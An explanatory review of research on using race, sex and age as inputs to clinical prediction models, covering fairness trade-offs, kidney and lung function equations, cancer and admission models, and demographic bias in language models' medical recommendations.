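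If the data exaggerate the link between age and disease, the method may help during training by letting the model attribute that link to the age input rather than to the signal features. This separation isn't guaranteed, however, and the model may still infer age from the signal. The method makes more sense for a covariate whose link with the disease is purely an artefact. In the lung sound collection, for example, averaging over the four recording devices would discard the association between one device and crackles, while the model could still learn how each device changes the sound.

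### Corrected models at new hospitals

A remedy can appear to work because researchers test it on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The networks covered every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. Two of the training methods gave more weight to small or poorly served groups, and two used adversarial training.

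They defined a fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease. With standard training, gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over was about 20 points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they highlighted.

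On new patients from the Boston hospital, both reweighting and adversarial training could nearly close the fairness gap in detecting an enlarged heart while keeping a similar AUROC. But other measures got worse. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no disease, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration differences between groups (correlation −0.85 for age).

A corrected network's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC at the other hospitals, but its fairness gap often was not. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive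 but weak for another three.

A gap between men and women can appear when a model is tested in a new place. One network, trained on Stanford data to recognise X-rays with no disease, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women about equally often on that data. When researchers tested it in Boston, the rate of this error rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women.

Testing at a new hospital shows whether a model would harm patients there, which none of the other tests can do. It doesn't show why a model fails, because the scanners, the patients and the way doctors label disease all change at once. Any of these changes can make a model fail even if it doesn't use age or sex as a shortcut.

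Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. They compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing networks whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training did better than the other methods. They report p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, far smaller than 42 results could produce. The calculation presumably treated 1,000 resamplings of the same results as separate evidence, so these advantages are less certain than the p-values suggest.

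Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes the study's adversarially trained models as only slightly fairer on new patients than the reweighted ones. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients and, if they have enough data, to train their own.

### What else disappears with age

The selection rule from Yang and colleagues might seem to imply that developers should remove as much demographic information as they can. Parikh and colleagues argue that complete removal would be a mistake whenever a disease is more common in one group. If a model's features look the same in every group, it must flag the same share of each group. When the true shares differ, some of those flags have to be wrong:

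error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in how common the disease is

In the Boston ECG data, 31.7% of patients under 65 and 69.5% of those aged 80 or over had structural heart disease. If a model had no information about age in its features, its error rates in these two groups would add up to at least 37.8%, however good the ECGs were.

A gentler alternative is to make the features look alike among patients with the disease, and separately among patients without it. The model can then still flag more people in the group where the disease is more common. Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on five non-medical datasets and on chest X-rays, from which they had discarded half of the women with the disease. These are the results for fluid in the lungs:

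| Removal of sex information | AUROC for sex | AUROC for disease | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| From all patients together | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| From sick and healthy patients separately | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Both methods made the error rates more equal and hardly changed the AUROC for disease, but they made calibration much worse. With a gap of 0.80, the true odds of disease for a man and a woman with the same score differ by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.1 before the removal. A doctor who used the score to decide on treatment would systematically overtreat one sex or undertreat the other.

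Removal did more damage on some of the non-medical data, where groups differed more. On a Dutch census dataset, removing the information from everyone together reduced the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Neither method removed all the information in any dataset. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal partly because their methods also left some information behind. This would fit the results from Yang and colleagues, whose adversarial networks may have removed only the excess information about age.

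Removing demographic information separately from sick and healthy patients can also remove information about how severe a disease is. Suppose doctors usually discover a valve disease late in older people, so older patients have more severe disease than younger ones. Forcing the two age groups to have similar features would give a severely ill 80-year-old the same features as a moderately ill 50-year-old, and the model could no longer estimate how urgently the older patient needed treatment.

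Adversarial training on physiological signals can also remove useful signs of ageing, such as the effect of stiff arteries on a pulse wave, because it penalises any feature that predicts age. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping the smallest amount of demographic information that still allows accurate and fair predictions. A developer can look for that amount by increasing the penalty in steps and, at each step, checking accuracy, error rates and calibration on patients from the hospital that will use the model.

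## What happens to different groups when race or sex is an input?

Adding race or sex as an input often makes a model fairer by one measure and less fair by another. When Parikh and colleagues removed information about sex from their chest X-ray networks, error rates for men and women became more equal, but calibration became much less equal. The same conflict arises when developers remove nothing, because an imperfect model can't treat two groups equally on every measure if a disease is more common in one of them.

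### Measures that conflict

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 ways to measure fairness. Calibration within groups requires a predicted risk to mean the same thing in each group. Equal error rates require the model to miss the same share of sick patients in each group and to raise false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. Net benefit measures whether the resulting decisions do more good than harm:

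net benefit = sensitivity × disease rate − false alarm rate × (1 − disease rate) × w

Here w is the risk at which doctors start to act, expressed as odds. Doctors who act at a 10% risk accept up to nine false alarms for each case they find, so w is 1/9.

Suppose a model gives every patient a high or a low score. In both groups below, 40% of patients with a high score and 5% of those with a low score have the disease, so the model is perfectly calibrated in each.

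| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a low score | 500 | 800 |
| Disease rate | 22.5% | 12% |
| Sick patients missed | 11% | 33% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 39% | 14% |
| Net benefit | 0.167 | 0.067 |

The model misses three times as large a share of sick patients in group B as in group A. To bring that share down to 11%, doctors would also have to flag two thirds of group B's low scorers, who each have only a 5% risk. This would raise group B's false alarm rate from 14% to 71%.

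The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. If PPV is the share of flagged patients who are sick, then in any group:

false alarm rate = odds of disease × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If flagged patients in two groups are equally likely to be sick, and the model finds the same share of sick patients in both, then a larger share of healthy people must be falsely flagged in the group where the disease is more common.

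Net benefit is lower in group B partly because that group has fewer sick patients to find, so net benefit is more useful for comparing two models in the same group than for comparing groups. Only one of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found was designed to measure clinical usefulness in this way.

### Cancer that returns after surgery

Doctors must decide how closely to monitor each patient after colorectal cancer surgery. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) describes four models for predicting recurrence to guide this decision, built from the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let them change the effect of every other input, and the fourth used a separate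 model for each racial or ethnic group.

Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. The table compares the first two designs when doctors act on a predicted risk of 5% or more. Net benefit is a percentage of the highest possible value for each group.

| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | With race | False alarms, without race | With race | Net benefit, without race | With race |
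|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Adding race helped the model find more recurrences in every minority group, but it also led to more false alarms. For White patients, the model found fewer recurrences and raised fewer false alarms. Adding race also improved calibration for Black patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race could lead to inappropriate care for minority patients.

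Their other results are less favourable to the race term. The gap in false alarms between the best- and worst-served groups widened from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Overall AUROC stayed at 0.75, but it fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients. Net benefit fell for both White and Black patients. Closely monitoring all Hispanic patients would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than using any of the four models.

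Some of these differences are based on very few patients. The cancer returned in only about 61 of the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, so the drop in missed recurrences from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to roughly five patients.

The two more flexible designs had a lower AUROC in every group than the model without race. Separate models reduced the gap between groups in the share of missed recurrences to 1.2 points, but widened the gap in false alarms to 24.1 points. Khor and colleagues suspect that the minority groups were too small for such models.

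### A family history that means less

A race term can also help when an input is less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Of these adults, 69.1% were Black. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5% against 1.3%), but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know.

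A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but made no difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98). A model without race had to apply the same odds ratio, 1.26, to everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants.

The researchers then added race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups. Calibration improved for both groups, and Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the higher-risk half. If doctors used the model to choose whom to screen, they would screen more Black people. The AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants.

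Zink and colleagues consider underreported family history an important reason for these results, but underreporting alone can't explain an odds ratio near 1. If family history were really twice as common among Black participants as they reported, and multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.8 regardless of race, people with an unreported history would make up about 6% of those who reported none. They would raise that group's average risk by only 5%, so the odds ratio would still be about 1.7. Either many of the reported histories were also wrong, or family history predicts cancer less well among Black participants for some other reason.

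Most of the change in who counts as high risk probably came from something other than unreported family history. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer, and unreported family history could account for only a small part of that. Zink and colleagues mention differences in screening, access to care and environment. Madhusoodanan reports in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* that Zink thinks a race term might be unnecessary where family history is known to be well recorded. On these figures, better records would still leave much of the difference in risk.

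### Predicting a doctor's decision

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) reported a more worrying result in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, which used data from 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They trained two networks to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Both received the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and triage urgency rating, but only one also received race.

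The AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. But adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. Sensitivity fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients.

Specificity rose at the same time. In the 25,073 test visits by Black patients, the network given race missed about 735 more admissions than the one without it, and gave about 774 fewer false alarms. It therefore predicted the hospital's decisions for these patients slightly more accurately, but Licoppe and colleagues warn that a hospital using such a model might miss or delay admissions.

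In both the cancer studies and the admission study, adding race moved predictions for each group towards that group's recorded rate. Black patients had more recorded cancer, so adding race raised their predicted risk. It lowered their predicted chance of admission, because 28.6% of their visits had a recorded admission, compared with 43.4% for White patients.

The shift helps if the recorded rate reflects what patients need. A cancer diagnosis depends partly on who gets tested, but an admission is itself a decision by doctors and patients. If doctors admitted Black patients less readily than equally ill White patients, the network given race would learn to predict admission less often for Black patients who were just as ill. If more Black patients came to the emergency department with minor problems because they had no regular doctor, a lower prediction could be correct. Researchers can't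 tell from the data which explanation is right. Measuring sensitivity doesn't help, because it is calculated as if every past decision were correct.

A model that doesn't use race can still disadvantage a racial group if the outcome it is trained to predict is biased. Matos and colleagues cite an American model that used healthcare costs to represent health needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because unequal access to care reduced spending on them. When the recorded outcome may reflect unequal care, Matos and colleagues recommend fairness measures that don't rely on it, such as the share of each group that the model flags.

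Including race doesn't guarantee good calibration on new patients. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues applied older risk scores to a national American survey in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (2023). The ARIC score, which uses race, predicted 2.31 times as many cases of diabetes as were diagnosed among White people and 1.22 times as many among Black people. The Framingham score, which doesn't use race, overestimated the risk for White people and underestimated it for Black people. The comparison is rough because the diagnoses came from separate national statistics, not from following the survey participants.

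### Kidney function

Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. For years, the standard American equations raised this estimate for Black patients, by 21.2% in one equation and 15.9% in another, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. Black patients in the original studies had higher creatinine on average. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, so race stood in for a body measurement missing from the equations.

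Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their result falls below 20. The White patient would qualify, but the 15.9% adjustment would raise the Black patient's result to 20.9, which is too high. If the unadjusted result were 55, the White patient would meet the definition of chronic kidney disease (a result below 60), but the Black patient's adjusted result of 64 would not.

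*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that dropping the race adjustment from kidney function estimates would raise the share of Black adults with the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. In June 2022, the American transplant network required race-neutral estimates for all new patients on the waiting list. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this requirement did not at first help Black patients who were already on the list.

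Transplant centres then had to correct those patients' waiting times. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. The correction credited 109 of them with an average of 2.7 extra years of waiting time, which moves a patient closer to a transplant. Another 104 got no correction because their records lacked the required laboratory results.

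Removing the race adjustment has drawbacks too. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) argues that under the old equation, patients with the same directly measured kidney function got the same treatment whether or not they were Black. The race-free formula that replaced it changed more than the race adjustment, and Williams cites a projection that it would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes a statement that equations without race consistently underestimated the measured kidney function of African American patients. If so, some of the new diagnoses in Black patients would be wrong, and some White patients would lose correct ones.

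A more specific measurement could avoid part of this trade-off. Equations can use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, instead of creatinine or alongside it. Khor and colleagues cite kidney equations as a case where researchers replaced race with other factors and maintained accuracy within groups.

### Lung function

In a lung function test, the patient breathes out as hard as possible into a device that measures the volume of air. Doctors compare the result with the volume they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, many also adjusted the expected volume for race.

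*Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* found that the race-specific equation predicted that Black children would breathe out 12.9% less air in the first second than the race-neutral one did. If the same difference applied to adults, a Black adult who breathed out 3.0 litres when the race-neutral equation predicted 4.0 would be at 75% of normal, below the common limit of 80%. The race-specific equation would predict about 3.5 litres, so the same breath would be at 86% and be classed as healthy.

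In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to the race-neutral equation raised the measured severity of lung disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients. A worse result can help someone get treatment or compensation, but it can also keep them out of a job. Managed Healthcare Executive reported a national projection that the switch would disqualify 754,000 more Black people from firefighting, raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by $1.1 billion, and lower those to White veterans by $524 million. Mass General Brigham has made the switch and warns that the old equations may have understated some patients' disability.

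Patients' later lung function supports the race-neutral classification. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one centre. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral equation had similar lung function over time to Black patients who were abnormal by both equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled White patients who were normal by both.

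The asthma study found that the race-neutral equation identified reduced lung function in 2.5 to 4 times as many Black children with asthma symptoms as the race-specific equation did. This is weaker evidence, because an equation that labels more children as abnormal will find more of those with symptoms even if it is no more accurate.

*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* argues for including race. Its models fitted lung volumes less well without race, which could mean that race-neutral equations overdiagnose Black patients and miss disease in White ones. But a better fit shows only that race helps predict how much air people breathe out, not that a smaller volume is harmless. If polluted air or childhood illness had stunted lung growth in one group, a race-specific equation would fit well and treat the damage as normal. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve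 Models of Dyspnea* used breathlessness and CT scans as the outcomes instead, and found that race-specific equations offered no improvement.

Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, studied what race stands in for, using data from 159,893 adults in Britain and the United States with no history of smoking or lung disease. They found that race partly stands in for sitting height. Two people of the same height can have torsos of different lengths, and the lungs are in the torso. After adjustment for standing height, sitting height explained a further 8% of the difference in lung volume between Black and White adults in the British data and 26% in the American data.

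The researchers then built equations from the British data, with and without race, and tested them on Americans. The table shows the change in average error when race was added, so a negative number means that adding race reduced the error.

| Inputs besides age and sex | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −29.5% | +1.8% | +22.1% |
| Height and sitting height | −20.5% | +9.3% | +23.8% |
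| Height, sitting height and waist | −0.9% | +6.7% | +35.6% |

Once the equation included sitting height and waist, adding race barely improved the estimates for Black Americans. Adding race made the estimates worse for Asian and Hispanic Americans, whichever body measurements the equation used. The British data had no Hispanic category, so the researchers entered Hispanic Americans as "other", a group made up of quite different people in Britain.

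Replacing race with body measurements leaves open what counts as healthy lung function. Current income, education and exposure to smoke explained little of the racial difference once the researchers adjusted for body size. But they had no measure of lifetime exposure, and childhood conditions can influence both growth and lung function. Waist size also changes with weight, so an equation that includes it may count some of the reduction in lung function from being overweight as normal.

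### ECG models by sex, race and age

Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, found little sign that a network trained to detect weak pumping in one sex fails in the other, even though men and women have different ECGs. Their network first learned general features from 983,200 ECGs without diagnoses. The researchers then trained versions of it to detect weak pumping in men only, women only, White patients only or non-White patients only. The versions trained on one sex had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 for both sexes. Those trained on only White or only non-White patients had an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every racial group.

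The first stage of training used a large and diverse collection, which probably explains part of this success. A network that had never processed a woman's ECG might do worse. A network that ranks women well could still miss more of them at a threshold chosen for men.

Adding race or sex as an input doesn't necessarily reduce an existing accuracy gap between groups. The Stanford heart failure network was less accurate for younger Black patients, and the gap was widest for young Black women. Its developers tried adding race, ethnicity, sex and age as inputs, training a separate network for each racial group, and training on equal numbers of patients from each group. None of these reduced the gap. Choosing a different risk threshold for each group improved a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, but a threshold can't change how the network ranks patients within a group.

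The Stanford network was also less accurate for older patients. Otabor and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the EchoNext research model, developed in New York, on patients in Boston, even though that model receives age as an input.

### Better on average, worse for some

Developers often assume that an extra input can only help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show how it can make predictions worse for a whole group, with an example of 101 people:

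| Group | Sick | Healthy | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Without age and sex, the best the model can do is call everyone healthy, which is wrong for 50 people. With them, it can add one point for being young and one for being a woman, and call anyone with at least one point sick. This correctly labels the young men and the old women as sick. But young women get two points, the highest score, although none of them is sick. Errors fall from 50 to 24, and all 24 are young women wrongly called sick.

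The model fails because it can only add the effects of age and sex. An ECG network that takes in age and sex just before a single-layer classifier has the same limitation. Giving each combination of age and sex its own term would solve the problem here, but it leaves fewer patients for learning each term.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real dataset on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding age and sex reduced the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those groups had only 123 and 49 people, so the increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one more among the men. The evidence across datasets is stronger, because at least one group had a statistically significant increase in errors on four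 of six medical datasets with the same standard kind of model.

They also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the error rate on test patients by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 8.1 points for White men, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The model with sex and race was wrong for 55.5% of Black women, which is worse than random guessing. A separate model for Black women lowered their error rate by 33.1 points. The test set had only about 400 people across six groups, so the exact figures are unreliable.

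Developers can check for this kind of harm by training one extra model without the group attributes and comparing the two models' errors in every group. If a group does worse with the attributes, doctors can use the simpler model for that group. Suriyakumar and colleagues also suggest testing whether a group would get better predictions by misreporting its attributes. In the kidney data, the error rate for men in the "other" race category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any different race category.

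### One case, several patients

With a language model, researchers can change a patient's stated race or sex by editing a few words. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. They wrote each case in 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version had no demographic label, and the others described the patient as a member of different social groups.

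The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the text described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. The models were more likely to recommend CT and MRI scans for patients described as having a high income.

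A patient's sex can justify a different answer, as it does with ST elevation, but a high income gives no medical reason for a scan when the symptoms and test results are the same. The models may have learned this pattern from records and articles about a health system where richer patients get more tests.

Changing a prompt can also affect groups differently even when the text doesn't mention race. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o judged whether skin lesions in photographs were cancerous. The model was about equally accurate for lighter and darker skin at first, but adding some solved examples to the prompt made it more accurate for darker skin and less accurate for lighter skin. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenFlamingo, a smaller model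 whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. A hospital that tests a language model for fairness would therefore need to repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt.

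## When should race, sex or age be allowed as an input?

Adding race helped a colorectal cancer model find more recurrences in minority patients, but it lowered an admissions model's predictions for Black and Hispanic patients. Researchers who know these results still disagree about whether race belongs in a model. Some would use any input that improves a prediction. Others would ban race, use it only to check a model's errors, or replace it with the factors it stands in for. Age and sex are less disputed, though some of the same objections apply to them.

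### Using everything that predicts

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) argue in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* that patients of all races do better when doctors base decisions on race together with everything else they can observe. They call race "not a particularly special covariate", so the argument applies to age and sex too.

Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects for anyone with a risk above 10%, and a group of patients with identical test results has an average risk of 9%. A doctor who knows only these results would treat none of them. If half the patients belong to a racial group with a risk of 6% and half to one with a risk of 12%, a doctor who also uses race would treat the second half, who would benefit, and the first half's care would stay the same. If the risks were instead 8% and 14%, the average would be 11%, so a doctor who didn't use race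 would treat everyone. Using race would then spare the first half a treatment that does them more harm than good. Knowing a patient's race should not make care worse on average for either group, because the doctor can still make the decision that seemed best without it.

This reasoning requires accurate risk estimates for each group and an outcome that reflects what patients need, but neither is guaranteed. The kidney injury model that used sex and race was inaccurate for Black women, and the admissions model predicted doctors' decisions rather than patients' needs.

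### Inequality that looks like biology

Critics object that a race input makes the effects of inequality look like biology. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute over a calculator for women deciding whether to attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original version predicted a higher chance of success for White women than for Black or Hispanic women. Success rates did differ this way, but the review suggests that race was a proxy for unrecorded factors such as income, education and access to care.

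Critics suspect that the calculator affected whom doctors encouraged to try a vaginal birth. A Black woman who would have succeeded might have had another caesarean, with a longer recovery and a higher risk of infection, because of how other women's labours had ended. The calculator's developers later replaced it with a version without race that was about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy for each racial group.

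Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, reply that prediction and explanation are different tasks. In their view, race affects health only indirectly, through racism, but it can still predict illness because it correlates with unmeasured causes. This is statistically correct, but people easily forget the distinction. For example, researchers attributed the race term in the old kidney function equations to muscle mass, and doctors used those equations for years.

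A second objection is that a model can repeat past patterns of care. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give an example from intensive care. If some hospitals treat very ill patients less aggressively, a model trained on many hospitals may predict more deaths for the kinds of patients those hospitals see. Doctors who trust the model may then withdraw treatment from such patients sooner, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm its predictions. The review by Coots and colleagues raises a similar concern about models that predict how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of differences in income and where people live, so a model could give them lower priority.

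Removing race as an input would not break the cycle in intensive care, because the cycle can arise without it. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) examine four ways that race enters a model: as an input, through a measurement already adjusted for race, through other inputs that reveal it, and through separate models for each race. They find that in all four cases the obvious fix fails to eliminate the bias, often because the historical data still contain it.

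Suppose, for example, that a model learned from kidney function results that laboratories' equations had raised by 15.9% for Black patients. Deleting the race column leaves the adjustment in those results. If the laboratory then stops adjusting, a Black patient's result of 64 becomes 55. Black patients with a 55 in the training data had worse kidney function than this patient, so the model may overestimate the patient's risk until someone retrains it.

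These objections are weaker for age and sex. A date of birth is exact, and a smaller heart changes an ECG regardless of the history of a country's hospitals. But sex can still be a proxy for a better measurement, such as height, and an age effect can come from how researchers recruited patients.

### Auditing with race, or replacing it

One compromise is to use race to test a model but not to make predictions. No patient then gets a different result because of the race listed in an administrative record, and researchers can still see whether the model fails one group more often. But they may find an error they can't correct. In the southeastern US data on colorectal cancer, a model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. An audit would have revealed this, but correcting it would have required either race or another input that explained the difference.

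The developers of UTICalc, the calculator for urinary infections in small children, tried another compromise before they removed race in 2022. According to Anderson and colleagues, the 2020 version kept race as an input but warned doctors when it was the deciding factor in a positive result. Doctors could then judge whether to follow the recommendation, but the warning didn't explain what race was standing in for.

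Replacing race with the factors it stands in for works best when developers can measure those factors. Sitting height and waist size made race almost unnecessary for estimating lung volume in Black Americans. Lifetime exposure to pollution or poor care is much harder to measure, so a developer might use the patient's postal code instead.

Patients may be more comfortable with race as an input than with postal code. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* reports an online survey of 994 people in 43 countries in January 2026. When asked about a hypothetical cancer risk calculator, more people were comfortable than uncomfortable with it using race or ethnicity, by 62.4 percentage points. For postal code, the difference was 14.5 points. 87.9% were comfortable with the use of race or ethnicity if a clinician explained the reason for it, and 12.8%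 thought that medicine should never use race or ethnicity.

The survey also asked about lung, kidney and cardiovascular calculators. Between 40.0% and 47.6% of respondents preferred the version with race, and between 16.7% and 28.2% preferred the one without. The findings were similar across countries and racial groups, and among people who had experienced racism in health care.

The participants were volunteers with a median age of 32, so they don't represent the older patients who most often need these calculators. The version with race never had majority support. The share of people who felt that the racial categories did not represent them well ranged from 22.1% for a bone fracture calculator to 42.9% for the cardiovascular one. This is also a practical problem, because a calculator can apply the wrong adjustment to someone who fits none of its categories.

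### Shared decisions and scarce treatments

Paulus and Kent argue that the answer depends on the decision. In some decisions, the patient and the doctor both want the most accurate estimate of the patient's risk. Paulus and Kent call such estimates non-polar predictions. For example, a man with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer has to decide whether to have a biopsy. If the model overestimates his risk, he may have a painful biopsy he doesn't need, and if it underestimates his risk, he may go without a biopsy that would have found a cancer. Paulus and Kent argue that including race improves these decisions for every group if it adds information that the other inputs lack.

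Other decisions ration something scarce. A patient with failing kidneys wants a place on the transplant list, and a lower estimate of kidney function brings that place sooner. An accurate estimate may hurt this patient's chances if it is just above the limit for joining the list. Paulus and Kent call these predictions polar, because one end of the scale is always better for the patient. Polar predictions also include those used to decide on measures that patients usually want to avoid, such as involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital.

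The same number can serve both purposes. A doctor may use an estimate of kidney function to choose a safe drug dose, where accuracy is in everyone's interest, and a transplant centre may use it to decide when a patient's waiting time begins. Approving race as an input for dosing would therefore not settle whether it should be allowed for transplant waiting times.

Two ideas of equal treatment conflict in rationing. Under anticlassification, nobody should be treated differently because of race, which is a reason not to use race as an input. Under antisubordination, institutions should reduce the disadvantages of groups that have fared worse, which may require taking race into account. The conflict is about what fairness means, so better data can't resolve it.

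In shared decisions, trying to make results equal can harm the people it is meant to help. Coots and colleagues show this in their review with a lung cancer model that recommends a CT scan when a person's risk exceeds 2%. At this threshold, the model would recommend a scan for 62% of White people in their data, 74% of Black people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lower it to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian people. Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan likely to benefit them, and many Hispanic and Asian people would have scans likely to do more harm than good. This conclusion assumes that the model estimates risk accurately and that 2% is the right threshold for everyone.

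### How often race changes the decision

Including race in a model may rarely change what a doctor does, even when it improves the predictions. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) studied this with three established American risk models that include race, for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They applied the first two to people from a national health survey and the lung cancer model to people from a screening trial.

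They also calculated each person's risk without race by averaging the risks for all racial groups, weighted by how common each group was among people with the same other characteristics. The averaged risks were often wrong for particular groups. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of both cancers.

The researchers then compared the resulting decisions. They counted the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, or would develop it, as 1. The cost of treating anyone equals the risk threshold, because at that risk the expected benefit and cost should balance:

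expected value of treating a patient = patient's risk − threshold

| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| People with the same decision either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit with race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

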